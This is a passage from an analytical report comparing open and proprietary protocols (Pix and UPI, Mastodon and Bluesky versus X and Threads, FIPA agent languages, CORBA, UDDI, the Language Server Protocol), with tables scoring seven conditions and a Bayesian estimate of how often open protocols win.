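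But neither Pix nor UPI meets the definition of an open win, because each has a single body that controls access and changes. Brazil's central bank publishes Pix's technical documents, and NPCI published a draft specification for UPI in 2015, but a programmer who follows them still has to connect through a regulated institution. From 2020 until the end of 2024, NPCI also used its control over access to limit how many users WhatsApp's payment service could have.

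UPI and Pix are best classified as hybrid outcomes. They could also count as proprietary wins if the operators' right to refuse a connection is given more weight, but neither classification adds to the number of open wins. Both cases show that a proprietary network with a huge installed base can lose most of a country's everyday payments when the state brings in both sides of the market at once. Visa and Mastercard couldn't require Indian shops to accept cards, even though they had far more money than NPCI.

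### The seven conditions

| Condition | 402 and SET against card numbers in web forms | UPI and Pix against cards |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | Almost none: shops and buyers each had to wait for the other | Little for a single bank, but central organisation brought in many at once |
| Free working code | None for 402 payments; companies sold SET products | Not decisive: access depended on the operator |
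| Largest firm's interest in connecting | Visa and Mastercard backed SET but earned fees on web forms too | Against for the card networks, but they could not block a system the banks had joined |
| Control of identity and contacts | Banks issued card numbers, which worked at any shop | Pix users can move their keys between banks; a UPI address names the app's partner bank |
| Need for central handling of abuse | High: card rules already settled who bore fraud losses | High: the operators set common rules for disputes and fraud |
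| Public money or mandate | None of importance | Decisive in Brazil, strong in India |
| Pace of change | Slow: SET was still in trials two years after its announcement | Fast: one operator could add features for every bank |

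## Social media federation

No government has ordered the big social networks to connect, whereas Brazil's central bank could order banks to join Pix. People on X, formerly Twitter, can follow only other X users. Two open protocols offer an alternative. ActivityPub links Mastodon with other services in a network called the fediverse, and the AT Protocol links Bluesky with other hosts and apps. Both had an unusual chance to grow after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and many of its users looked for another service. Most of those who tried Mastodon did not stay, and X and Meta's Threads are now about two hundred times the size of Mastodon and Bluesky combined.

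### How a post travels under ActivityPub

ActivityPub resembles email and XMPP in that anyone can run a server and each user has an account on one of them. Every account has an inbox for incoming messages and an outbox for outgoing ones. Suppose Ana's account is on example.org and Ben's is on example.net:

1. Ben searches for @ana@example.org. His server asks hers where to find Ana's profile, using a lookup method called WebFinger. The profile gives the addresses of her inbox and outbox.
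2. Ben clicks "follow". His server sends a request to Ana's inbox, and her server adds him to her list of followers.
3. Ana writes a post, which her server puts in her outbox.
4. Her server sends a copy to the inbox of every user she has addressed, as O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol* explains. If 50 of her followers are on Ben's server, it can send one copy to a shared inbox instead of 50.
5. Ben's server checks that the message really came from example.org and shows him the post. If he likes it, his server sends a "Like" back to Ana's inbox, an example that W3C (2016) used in a draft of the protocol.

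The final standard does not specify how servers should sign their messages to prove where they came from. Most servers use HTTP Signatures, but the omission has caused compatibility problems, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core.

A server also has only the posts that other servers have sent it or that it has fetched. So Ben may see three replies to a post that has thirty, and his searches may miss people nobody on his server follows.

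### How the AT Protocol divides the work

Bluesky began in 2019 as a Twitter project and later became a separate company. Its engineers wanted several providers for every part of the network, easy switching between them, and an app that hid this complexity from users (Graber, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*).

When a user posts, their app saves the post on their personal data server, which stores everything they publish. A relay collects new posts from all the servers and passes them on as a single stream. An application such as Bluesky reads the stream, counts likes and replies, and assembles each user's timeline. Other services can use the same stream to label abusive posts or offer their own selections of posts, according to *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a network for astronomers built on the AT Protocol.

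Ana's account has a permanent identifier that does not contain the name of her host. A public record links the identifier to her current host and to her handle, which is a domain name such as ana.example. If she changes hosts, only the record has to change, and she keeps her posts and followers. A Mastodon address, like an XMPP address, contains the name of the user's server. Mastodon users who move can redirect their followers to a new address, but they can't move their old posts.

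The two designs also differ in which parts are expensive to run. A Mastodon server mostly handles posts that its own users have asked for, so a hobbyist can run one for a few friends. Hosting a few people's data for Bluesky is cheap too, but an app that shows the whole network has to process everyone's posts. *Bluesky this week* (2026), a report from the network-tracking site bskycheck, lists 25 million posts in one week of November 2026. Starting an independent host is therefore much easier than starting an independent version of the app.

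### From OpenSocial to Mastodon

Earlier attempts to open up social media found few users or solved a different problem. Google launched OpenSocial in 2007 with MySpace and other networks. It let developers write one app for several networks, but it didn't let users follow people on other networks. OStatus, from 2010, connected independent servers, mainly those running a free alternative to Twitter called StatusNet. In the same year, four students at New York University raised about $200,000 for Diaspora, a network of independent servers intended to compete with Facebook. Diaspora used its own protocol, so supporters of federation were split between separate networks.

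Eugen Rochko, a German programmer, released Mastodon in 2016 as free software that worked much like Twitter. It originally used the OStatus protocol. Mastodon was already using ActivityPub when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, approved that protocol in January 2018.

By the end of 2021, Mastodon was already having more trouble keeping people than attracting them. Mastodon (2021) reported 2.7 million accounts on 2,551 active servers, but only 244,634 active users. It had added 930,724 accounts that year, while the number of active users rose by only 814.

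### Who moved from Twitter

Mastodon had about 470,000 active users at the end of September 2022 and gained more than 2 million in the 31 days after Musk bought Twitter, according to Mastodon's own statistics, cited in *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026).

In *Flocking to Mastodon*, Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023) studied the first weeks of this movement. They collected about 2 million tweets that mentioned Mastodon or leaving Twitter, and matched 136,009 Twitter users to Mastodon accounts by looking for Mastodon addresses in the tweets and in their authors' profiles. About a fifth of these accounts were created before Musk bought Twitter. In a sample of about 13,000 users, on average only 5.99 per cent of the people each user followed on Twitter had also moved.

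The median user in the study followed 787 accounts on Twitter, of which about 47 would have been on Mastodon at the average rate. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the first people to leave an established network lose the most, and these users could avoid that loss only by staying on Twitter as well.

Nearly all Twitter users who joined Mastodon seem to have kept tweeting at first. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) examined about 2,000 users and found that 98.49 per cent had tweeted in the 30 days before joining Mastodon and 99.14 per cent in the 30 days after, though a month is too short to show who left Twitter later. Bin Zia and colleagues found that on average only 1.53 per cent of a user's Mastodon posts were identical to their tweets. Discussion of the fediverse and the migration dominated Mastodon, while Twitter had more about entertainment and politics, so someone who wanted to read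 about football had little reason to stay on Mastodon.

### How many stayed

For about a year, two studies followed people who had moved from Twitter to Mastodon. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) checked the date of each user's latest post. It found that 69 per cent remained active after one month, 55 per cent after three months and 45 per cent after six. More than a quarter had posted in the month before the October 2023 check.

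Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 academics who had added their names to public lists of scholars on Mastodon. Of these, 7,505 posted there at least once in November 2022, but only 2,398 (32 per cent) did in October 2023. Most of the 3,131 who had given a usable Twitter name had gone back to Twitter.

These academics should have been easier to keep than most people, because they had moved at the same time, they shared interests, and many followed one another. Those on servers devoted to their own field stayed more often, but the study can't show that the servers kept them active, because the keenest users may have been more likely to choose them. Academics with a large presence on Twitter were more likely to give up on Mastodon. Even the academics who kept posting gained followers slowly.

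Birchler's estimate is much lower. About 7 million people have opened Mastodon accounts since Musk took over Twitter, and he calculates that 3 to 5 per cent of them were still active in October 2026. The rate is lower partly because three more years had passed. The studies also covered people who had publicly announced their new accounts, and they were probably more committed than someone who signed up out of curiosity. Birchler notes that some accounts belong to bots or are duplicates, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

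### A few big servers

Bin Zia and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the people who moved were on the largest 25 per cent of servers, and called this a paradox for a decentralised network. This is less concentrated than it sounds, because the users had spread over 2,879 servers. The largest quarter is therefore about 720 servers, far more than the handful of companies that host most email. But more newcomers joined mastodon.social, the biggest server, than any other, and Mastodon's own organisation runs it.

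People on smaller servers were more active, and those who ran a server just for themselves posted more than twice as often as people on the bigger servers. About 4 per cent of those who moved from Twitter had already switched servers, typically from a large general one to one about a subject such as history or artificial intelligence. They usually followed friends. On average, 47 per cent of the people they knew from Twitter who had also moved were on the second server at some point, compared with 11 per cent on the first.

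Bluesky's accounts are more concentrated, although its protocol makes switching easier. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large-scale measurement of the network, covering users' activity and the range of providers for each component. The company had opened hosting to outsiders only in February of that year, and by November 2026 they still had few users. In the week that bskycheck reported, about 3 per cent of new accounts (4,357 of 138,076) were created on independent hosts. Eurosky, a European host, had 40,302 accounts, less than 0.1 per cent of Bluesky's total. Most people accept the host their app offers, which for Bluesky is the company's own.

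### Active users in 2026

Monthly active users are the best common measure, because The Next Web reported in *Threads hits 500 million users, and adds a feed control* that Meta would not give a current daily figure for Threads. The monthly figures come from several places:

- Social Media Today took the number for X from a filing by SpaceX, X's owner. It may include people who use only X's sister product, the chatbot Grok.
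- The number for Threads comes from Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026).
- The number for Mastodon follows from Birchler's figures. Another count, the undated *Monthly Active Users*, put it at 798,673, out of about 1 million for the fediverse services it listed.
- The number for Bluesky is the least certain. It comes from an undated forum post, *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, which cites a public tracker and gives a peak of 15.12 million a year earlier.

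| Network | Monthly active users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| X | About 550 million | March 2026 |
| Threads | 500 million | June 2026 |
| Bluesky | Under 5 million | Undated; 2.7 million were active in one week of November 2026 |
| Mastodon | About 730,000 | October 2026 |

Mastodon and Bluesky together have about half of one per cent of the total, which counts people once for each network they use. Public trackers miss Bluesky users who only read, but even if Bluesky had 20 million monthly users, the two networks would still have only about 2 per cent.

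Having to choose a server may put some people off Mastodon, but it can't be the main reason that so many leave, as critics often claim. Bluesky spares its users that choice, yet at most about 10 per cent of its accounts are active in a month, compared with 7 per cent of Mastodon's. The Bluesky percentage is based on a total of 48 million accounts in December 2026, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats*.

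### Threads connects, partly

Threads is a test of whether a large firm will connect to an open network. Meta promised to support ActivityPub when it launched Threads in July 2023, although no law required it to. Adam Mosseri, the executive in charge, said people who left Threads should be able to take their audience with them.

In March 2024 Meta began letting adults with public profiles in the United States, Canada and Japan share their Threads posts with the fediverse. Mastodon users can follow these accounts, and any likes and replies they send go back to Threads. By June 2025, Threads users who had switched on sharing could also search for people on Mastodon and follow them.

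The connection between Threads and Mastodon has large gaps. Sharing is off unless a Threads user turns it on, so Mastodon users can't follow most people on Threads. When Meta added Mastodon posts to Threads in 2025, it put them in a separate feed, not the main one that people see first. Threads still had no way for users to move their accounts and followers to another server by then, although Instagram head Adam Mosseri had suggested it would.

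Meta does not appear to have published how many Threads users have turned on sharing with the fediverse. If 1 per cent had, that would be 5 million people, almost seven times as many as use Mastodon. Meta would then be the largest operator in the fediverse and could damage it by leaving, as Google damaged XMPP when it withdrew. Hundreds of server operators pledged in 2023 to block Threads, partly for this reason.

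Katz and Shapiro's model explains Meta's half-hearted approach fairly well. In 2023 Threads was a newcomer competing with Twitter, and a promise of openness might have reassured writers tired of depending on one owner. But a connection to all of Mastodon would now let a Threads user reach only about 0.15 per cent more people, so Meta has little commercial reason to improve the connection.

Twitter had more to lose, so it made moving to Mastodon harder. In December 2022 it briefly blocked links to Mastodon, and in 2023 it ended the free data access that had let people find which of their contacts had moved.

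Threads grew because people could sign up with their Instagram account and immediately follow the same people, which had nothing to do with ActivityPub. People who joined Mastodon had to find their friends again. Threads overcame Twitter's network effect as a newcomer by using contacts that Meta already controlled.

### Has federation failed?

The case that social media federation has failed rests mainly on low use. Mastodon has lost more than two-thirds of its active users since its peak in late 2022, and Bluesky has lost a similar share of its own. Birchler, who supports Mastodon and has given it money, argues that the well-known writers reported to be returning to X are only doing what most people who try Mastodon do, which is leave. Karpf (2026), in *Bluesky is a record store*, accepts that Bluesky recreated much of what people had liked about Twitter, but describes the migration as incomplete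 and Bluesky as a niche. Politicians and media organisations have largely stayed on X.

Federation also depends on a lot of unpaid work. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes how server operators, most of them volunteers, had to respond urgently to a serious flaw in the programming language PHP in October 2026. Some took their servers offline temporarily. Operators of the TechHub server were also fighting spam from hijacked accounts, which they couldn't simply ban because the accounts belonged to legitimate users.

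Supporters of federation answer that size is the wrong measure. One of them, the developer Jeff Johnson, is not sure that Mastodon should grow at all (quoted in Tsai, *Mastodon 5*, 2026). A network without shareholders can survive with few users, and Mastodon has lasted ten years. Pebble, Post and Koo, three proprietary networks that also hoped to attract people from Twitter, had all closed by the end of 2024.

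A second reply, made in *The Astrosky Ecosystem*, is that if Bluesky's company turned against its users, they could move their data to other hosts and carry on in a copy of the app. Two groups, Blacksky and Eurosky, are already building the necessary services. The option to leave could protect even people who never move, because the company knows they can. But nobody has tried moving millions of users at once, and leaving a host that refuses to help requires a backup and a recovery key, which most people probably don't have.

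The weakest of the replies is that Mastodon is growing slowly. Mastodon has been shrinking since the summer of 2023, and the number of people who tried it and left keeps rising. It still has three times as many active users as at the end of 2021, so one could argue that each crisis at Twitter leaves it a little larger.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Federation works for people who want a social network that no company controls. But most people use networks whose owners can refuse a connection, so this contest counts as a proprietary win. Threads users reach one another through Meta's own systems, and ActivityPub is optional, so Threads doesn't make the result a hybrid. ActivityPub was approved almost nine years ago, which is within the five to ten years that Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting before judging a protocol. The AT Protocol opened to outside hosts less than three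 years ago, so its result is provisional.

### The seven conditions

| Condition | ActivityPub against X and Threads | AT Protocol against X and Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | Little for a person whose friends stayed on Twitter; more for groups that moved together | The same |
| Free working code | Yes, from 2017, when Mastodon adopted ActivityPub | Yes |
| Largest firm's interest in connecting | Against: X stayed closed; Threads connected in part while it was a newcomer | Against: neither X nor Threads connects |
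| Control of identity and contacts | Addresses depend on the server; Twitter and Instagram controlled the contacts people already had | Identity is separate from the host, but contacts on X stay behind |
| Need for central handling of abuse | High, and mostly left to volunteers on each server | High: the company moderates its app, and others can add labels |
| Public money or mandate | Small grants, and some public bodies run servers; no duty to connect | Little |
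| Pace of change | Slow: a small organisation and many volunteers | Faster: one company runs the main app and most hosting |

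## Earlier standards for software agents and web services

The protocols closest in function to today's AI agent protocols let one program request information or work from another. Engineers have published open protocols of this kind since the early 1990s. Most attracted few users, but rarely because of competition from proprietary protocols. The clearest success is the Language Server Protocol, which Microsoft published in 2016 for code editors.

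### Messages about beliefs

The software agents of the 1990s were programs that could act on their own and, in theory, negotiate with agents that other people had built. Researchers funded by DARPA gave them a shared language called KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Each KQML message combined content with a speech act, which is something one does by speaking, such as telling, asking or promising. "Raining" could be a statement in one message and a question in another. But KQML did not define its speech acts precisely, and projects developed dialects that other projects' agents could not understand. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) cites these vague definitions as one reason KQML never spread widely.

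The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to solve the problem with exact definitions. Its standard of December 2002 defines 22 acts, including proposing, refusing and subscribing. In simplified form, a weather agent could tell a travel agent that it is raining like this:

```
(inform
  :sender weather-agent
  :receiver travel-agent
  :content "weather(today, raining)"
  :language Prolog)
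```

The speech act is "inform", and the last line names the language of the content. FIPA (2002) defined "inform" by what the sender believes beforehand and what it wants to achieve:

$$\text{before: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad \text{intended effect: } B_j\varphi$$

Here $i$ is the weather agent, $j$ is the travel agent, $\varphi$ is the claim that it is raining, and $B$ means "believes". The weather agent must believe it is raining. It must not think the travel agent already has a view, whether firm ($\mathit{Bif}$) or tentative ($\mathit{Uif}$). It must also intend the travel agent to believe it is raining, though the travel agent may decide not to trust the weather agent.

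Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody can check such conditions from outside. If the weather agent reports rain on a dry day, it broke the rule if it believed the day was dry, but complied if a faulty sensor misled it. Reading its code may not show which happened, because few programs contain a list labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists can still behave differently. The owners of two agents therefore couldn't establish which one was at fault when an exchange went wrong, and Singh considered a standard useless if compliance with it couldn't be tested. With SMTP, by contrast, anyone watching the connection can see whether a mail server returned code 250.

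FIPA's rules also suited only honest and helpful agents. At the end of a negotiation, a seller's agent could not use "inform" to confirm a price of $5 if it knew that the buyer's agent had already agreed to it. The 2002 standard kept this restriction and did not cover agents that had a reason to be insincere. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An agent that quoted a price might commit itself to honouring it for an hour, and anyone with a copy of the messages could check whether it kept that commitment.

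Programmers could use FIPA's message format and ignore the beliefs. JADE, a free platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the meaning of messages into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. Two decades after his original criticism, Singh wrote in his course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), that developers add their own undocumented layers of meaning to standard messages. Two agents could therefore exchange valid messages and still disagree about what they had promised.

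### FIPA from 1996 to 2005

Leonardo Chiariglione, an Italian engineer who led the MPEG group on video standards, proposed FIPA in a letter to friends in January 1996. Thirty-five people from seven countries attended the first meeting, in London that April, and members approved the first specifications in October 1997. In January 1999 four companies met in Seoul and connected agent platforms that ran on different hardware and operating systems, as Chiariglione recounts in *A World Of Peers*. FIPA had 56 members by June 2002. On 8 June 2005 the engineers' association IEEE accepted it as a standards committee, according to FIPA.

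By then the first specifications had been out for nearly eight years, long enough to judge them by Thaler and Aboba's measure. Ehtesham and colleagues report that FIPA's language stayed mostly in academic and defence projects, and they attribute this to its complexity and wordy encoding.

Another reason may be that few agents needed to communicate with agents that had different owners, which is when an open language becomes valuable. Chiariglione suggests using JADE to deliver spare parts around a large factory or to share out repair jobs among a utility's engineers. In both cases one company could own all the agents, so it could use any message format it liked. The Seoul trial showed that FIPA agents with different owners could work together, but it didn't give the owners a reason to connect them.

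FIPA's specifications were free to read, but they came without a patent licence. FIPA advised programmers to check for relevant patents and get any permission they needed before implementing the specifications. FIPA's agent communication language therefore falls slightly short of the definition of an open protocol, although patents aren't usually given as a reason for its low use.

### CORBA and DCOM

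Businesses in the 1990s had a more immediate need, which was to let a program on one computer use a program on another. The Common Object Request Broker Architecture (CORBA) was an open standard for this, published by a large consortium, the Object Management Group (OMG). Suppose a bank's mainframe had a program that looked up balances. The bank's programmers would describe the lookup in CORBA's interface language, stating that it took an account number and returned an amount. Tools would then generate the code to connect the mainframe to a clerk's PC, where a program could call the lookup as if it were on the same machine.

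Microsoft never adopted CORBA and instead promoted its own Distributed Component Object Model (DCOM), which did a similar job but worked only on Windows. Michi Henning, in *The Rise and Fall of CORBA* (2006), writes that Microsoft's decision kept much of the market on DCOM or undecided. But DCOM could not win either, because many companies also had computers that didn't run Windows, much as General Motors had machines that IBM's SNA didn't serve. Another company's Unix version of DCOM attracted little interest, and Microsoft dropped DCOM after several failed attempts to make it scale.

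CORBA was popular in the late 1990s but had become a niche product a few years later. Henning gives several outside causes, including the collapse of the internet bubble and the growth of the web, which CORBA did nothing to integrate with. But he considers CORBA's own defects more important. It sent data unencrypted, and every service needed its own opening in the company's firewall. A new version of a program usually couldn't communicate with older ones, so a company had to replace everything at once. One component had more than 200 lines of interface definitions, and Henning thought about 30 would have been enough.

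He traces these defects to the OMG's process. Many members voted on technology they barely understood. When companies submitted competing drafts, the OMG often asked them to merge all their features into one specification. It didn't require a working implementation before approving a standard, and some of its standards turned out to be impossible to implement. Suppliers also added their own features, which could make it surprisingly expensive to switch from one CORBA product to another and so lock customers in to one supplier despite the open standard.

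Henning had served on the OMG's architecture board, but by 2006 he was chief scientist of ZeroC, which made a competing product, so he was not a neutral source. His account is still credible because Mulvenna and Boland described OSI's committees in much the same way.

### Web services and their empty directory

After giving up on DCOM, Microsoft tried an open protocol, SOAP. It published SOAP with a smaller company, DevelopMentor, in late 1999, and the two later handed it to the W3C. SOAP puts requests and replies into XML, a text format for labelled data, and usually sends them over HTTP. Company firewalls already let web traffic through, so SOAP needed no new openings. Henning thought it naive to treat this as a solution to security, but called SOAP a masterstroke of market strategy because it drew suppliers away from CORBA.

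Two more standards were supposed to let programs find services without human help. The Web Services Description Language (WSDL) described a service, and Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI) was a directory of services. A shop that needed deliveries might have used them as follows:

1. A delivery company writes a WSDL file that lists what its service can do, what data each operation needs and where to send requests. A2A's "agent cards" now do a similar job for AI agents.
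2. The company registers the service in the UDDI directory.
3. The shop's software searches the directory for delivery services and downloads the file.
4. The software uses the file to build a SOAP request for a quote, sends it and reads the price from the reply.

Microsoft, IBM and the software company Ariba started UDDI in 2000, according to Microsoft. Anyone could publish in its public registry, and Microsoft, IBM and SAP each ran a copy. Kim and Rosu checked the registry every week from August 2003 to January 2004 for *A Survey of Public Web Services* (2004). It listed about 1,200 services, but about 67 per cent of the registrations did not lead to a WSDL file, and about 16 per cent of the services that had one were down. That leaves roughly 330 working services. The number with a valid file fell slightly over the six months.

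The three companies closed the registry on 12 January 2006. Their announcement, *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, said they had built it mainly to prove that UDDI worked, and had "met and far exceeded" this goal. It cited more than 50,000 entries, which is not a count of services. According to a franker post on a Microsoft developer blog, *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), the registry had no direct funding, and nobody checked the quality of its listings or removed dead ones. Both accounts can be true, because the registry could have shown that UDDI worked without anyone coming to depend on it. Companies continued to use UDDI for internal directories, where a manager could tell staff to keep the entries up to date.

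Search engines were better than public registries for finding web services, although they weren't designed for it. In *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* (2008), Al-Masri and Mahmoud collected possible services from the remaining registries and from search engines in October 2007. Only 242 of the registries' 1,405 listings (17 per cent) led to a valid service description, compared with 2,942 of the search engines' 3,672 results (80 per cent). Search engines revisit pages and drop dead links, while the registries relied on companies to correct their own entries. New directories of AI agents will face the same problem of keeping entries up to date.

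SOAP was widely used inside companies, but it gained a family of additional standards, called WS-*, that reminded many programmers of CORBA. *Corba and so on* (2006) repeats a joke that WS-* was turning into CORBA "with angle brackets to make it slower". Many public services moved to plain HTTP. A program could request an address such as example.org/weather/london and get the data back without SOAP or a WSDL file. Both approaches are open, so the change doesn't show whether openness helps a standard spread, but the simpler one did spread, as SSL had when it competed with SET.

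### The Language Server Protocol

Code editors point out errors as a programmer types and can jump to the place where the code defines a particular name. To do this, an editor needs detailed knowledge of the programming language. With the Language Server Protocol, a separate program called a language server supplies that knowledge. VS Code's *A Common Protocol for Languages* (2016), Microsoft's announcement, describes a typical session:

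1. The programmer opens a file, and the editor notifies the server.
2. The programmer changes the code. The editor sends the change, and the server returns any errors it finds.
3. The programmer asks where the code defines a name. The editor sends the request, and the server replies with a file and a position in it.
4. The programmer closes the file, and the editor notifies the server again.

Unlike FIPA's "inform", these messages assume nothing about beliefs. If the server returns the wrong position, the programmer can see the mistake.

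The usual argument for the protocol is arithmetical. If $m$ editors are each to support $n$ languages through separate plug-ins, programmers have to write $m \times n$ of them. With a shared protocol, each editor and each language needs only one implementation, which makes $m + n$. For 10 editors and 20 languages, the total falls from 200 to 30, and adding another language takes one new implementation instead of ten. The protocol reduces the total whenever

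$$mn > m + n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (m-1)(n-1) > 1.$$

With two editors and two languages, both methods need four implementations. With a single editor, the protocol needs one more than separate plug-ins do.

*Why LSP?* rejects this arithmetic as an explanation for the protocol's popularity. The explanation is doubtful because programmers would never have written all 200 plug-ins. Many languages had poor support in most editors, and Bork and Langer (2023) note that the quality of support varied widely from one editor to another. The arithmetic also can't explain why Microsoft, which was working on its own editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), wanted a protocol.

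Microsoft wanted to reuse existing software, but good tools for analysing C++ are usually written in C++, while VS Code is written in TypeScript, and combining the two in one program is hard. The Eclipse Foundation's *Language Server Protocol* explains that it is easier to run the C++ tool separately and exchange messages with it. VS Code was already using language servers for C# and TypeScript when Microsoft turned their messages into a general protocol, so the company standardised something that already worked, as Henning had urged standards bodies to do.

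The first outsiders to adopt the protocol also benefited at once. A language's developers could write one server and give every VS Code user good support, even if no other editor adopted the protocol. Each new server then gave other editors more reason to adopt it. The makers of the Eclipse Che editor had developed a similar protocol but dropped it for Microsoft's. Their project lead, Tyler Jewell, wrote in *CLangD + Eclipse Che* (2017) that about 20 languages had servers by then, and that customers requested one for C and C++ more than any other feature.

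Microsoft's interests had changed since its contest with CORBA. Windows was dominant in the 1990s, and a protocol that worked equally well on other systems would have made it easier for customers to leave Windows. In June 2016 VS Code was free and only about a year old, so Microsoft risked little by helping other editors and could benefit a great deal from language servers that other people wrote. Microsoft's behaviour in both periods fits Katz and Shapiro's model.

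The Language Server Protocol is now a de facto standard, according to *Editing Support for Software Languages*, a study of 30 language servers. Microsoft's competitors use it too. Google's tools for its Dart language, for example, take their protocol definitions from a file on Microsoft's site, as Dart's *The language server protocol* shows. MCP's designers also borrowed from it.

The Language Server Protocol still counts as a hybrid outcome because Microsoft has the final say over changes. Microsoft has less power over it than Google has over Android, since the editor and the server usually run on the same computer and don't need Microsoft's permission to connect. The protocol's closed competition was also weak because it consisted of many editors' separate plug-in systems rather than a single rival protocol.

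### Unused or beaten

Open standards can fail because a closed rival wins their users, as happened to XMPP, or because hardly anyone uses them. KQML, FIPA's language and the public UDDI registry went largely unused, and no closed equivalent took their place. CORBA did well for several years, but neither it nor its closed rival, DCOM, achieved lasting adoption.

Open standards seem to fail most often by going unused. OSI, SET and HTTP's 402 code went largely unused, whereas XMPP and ActivityPub attracted real communities but lost to closed networks. The true proportion of unused standards is probably higher than these examples suggest, since people rarely write histories of standards that nobody adopted.

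KQML, FIPA's language and UDDI had no clear proprietary competitor, so they don't meet the definition of a contest. Leaving them out of an estimate of how often open protocols win makes the prospects of a newly published open protocol look better than they are.

### The seven conditions

| Condition | KQML and FIPA | CORBA against DCOM | Public UDDI registry | Language Server Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
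| Benefit to lone adopters | Little: an agent needed others to deal with | Some: it linked one company's mixed machines | Little: a directory with few services attracted few searches | Yes: one server reached everyone who used VS Code |
| Free working code | Yes, including JADE | Yes, but too late to restore confidence | Yes, though large suppliers also bundled it with paid products | Yes, from the start |
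| Largest firm's interest in connecting | No firm dominated | Against: Microsoft promoted DCOM | In favour, but without lasting funding | In favour: each server made VS Code more useful |
| Control of identity and contacts | Each platform kept a directory of its agents | Each company named its own services | Providers controlled their own listings and addresses | Not needed |
| Need for central handling of abuse | Unresolved: FIPA assumed sincere agents | Low inside a company; weak security limited wider use | High: nobody checked the listings | Low: both programs usually ran on one computer |
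| Public money or mandate | American military research money for KQML; European money for JADE | Little | Little | Little |
| Pace of change | Moderate: FIPA issued three sets of specifications by 2000 | Slow, and upgrades broke older programs | Moderate | Fast: one firm could revise it |

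## How often open protocols won, and under which conditions

Open protocols won two of the eleven contests in the preceding histories, and proprietary protocols won four. Another four ended in a hybrid, and in one neither side achieved lasting adoption. The open wins were TCP/IP and email, the examples people usually give when they say open protocols win.

| Contest | Outcome | Benefit to lone adopters | Free working code | Largest firm's interest in connecting | Control of identity and contacts | Need for central handling of abuse | Public money or mandate | Pace of change |
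|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP against SNA, DECnet and IPX | Open | Yes | Yes | Against | No computer maker | Low | Money for code and networks | Slow |
| Internet mail against closed mail services | Open | Yes | Yes | In favour | Organisations with their own domain | Low at first | Money for code and networks | Slow |
| XMPP against AIM, MSN and Yahoo | Proprietary | Little | Yes | Against | Each service | Moderate | Little | Moderate |
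| XMPP and Matrix against phone apps | Proprietary | Little | Yes | Against | Users keep phone numbers | High | European law, with little effect | Fast |
| RCS against iMessage | Hybrid | Little | Not decisive | Against until 2023 | Users keep phone numbers | High | Possible pressure from the EU | Slow |
| Android against Symbian, BlackBerry, Windows and iOS | Hybrid | Yes | Yes | Against | Users keep numbers but lose apps | Moderate | Little | Fast |
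| HTTP's 402 code against cards | Proprietary | Almost none | No | Weak | Banks | High | None | Slow |
| UPI and Pix against cards | Hybrid | Little | Not decisive | Against | Banks and apps, though Pix keys can move | High | Strong | Fast |
| ActivityPub and the AT Protocol against X and Threads | Proprietary | Little | Yes | Mostly against | Twitter and Instagram | High | Little | Slow to moderate |
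| CORBA against DCOM | No adoption | Some | Yes, but late | Against | Each company | Low | Little | Slow |
| Language Server Protocol against separate plug-ins | Hybrid | Yes | Yes | In favour | Not needed | Low | Little | Fast |

UPI and Pix share a row because they have similar designs and beat the same card networks. ActivityPub and the AT Protocol share another because they compete for the same users. Splitting both rows would add one hybrid win and one proprietary win, so open protocols would have won two of thirteen contests. The table excludes TCP/IP's defeat of OSI and SSL's defeat of SET because both sides in each contest were open.

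### Three ways to count

Two wins in eleven is 18 per cent, but a raw share is a poor estimate when there are so few cases. If open protocols had lost three contests out of three, the raw share would imply that they could never win. A common remedy is to start with a uniform prior, which means treating every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. After $s$ wins in $n$ contests, the average of the possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the record, is

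$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimated win rate is the share of contests won after adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. Three wins in eight contests, for example, would give 4/10, or 0.40. The same method gives a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true rate. In this example the range is about 0.17 to 0.66, so eight contests would leave a great deal of doubt.

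These are the results for the actual cases:

| Method | Wins | Cases | Raw share | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open wins only | 2 | 11 | 18% | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Each hybrid as half a win | 4 | 11 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.61 |
| Open wins only, with unopposed failures added | 2 | 14 | 14% | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.36 |

How to count hybrids depends on what one wants from openness. A developer who fears that a company might cut off access should count only the open wins. A manufacturer that mainly wants free code benefited from Android, so it could reasonably count hybrids as full wins. On that count, open protocols won six of eleven, which narrowly supports the claim that they usually win.

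KQML, FIPA's agent communication language and the public UDDI registry all failed without facing a proprietary competitor. Anyone publishing a new protocol should count such failures when estimating its chances, and there were almost certainly more than these three.

On the strict count, the chance that the true rate is above one half is about 2 per cent. This assumes that the contests are independent and typical of contests in general, and neither assumption is quite true.

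### How the choice of cases changes the answer

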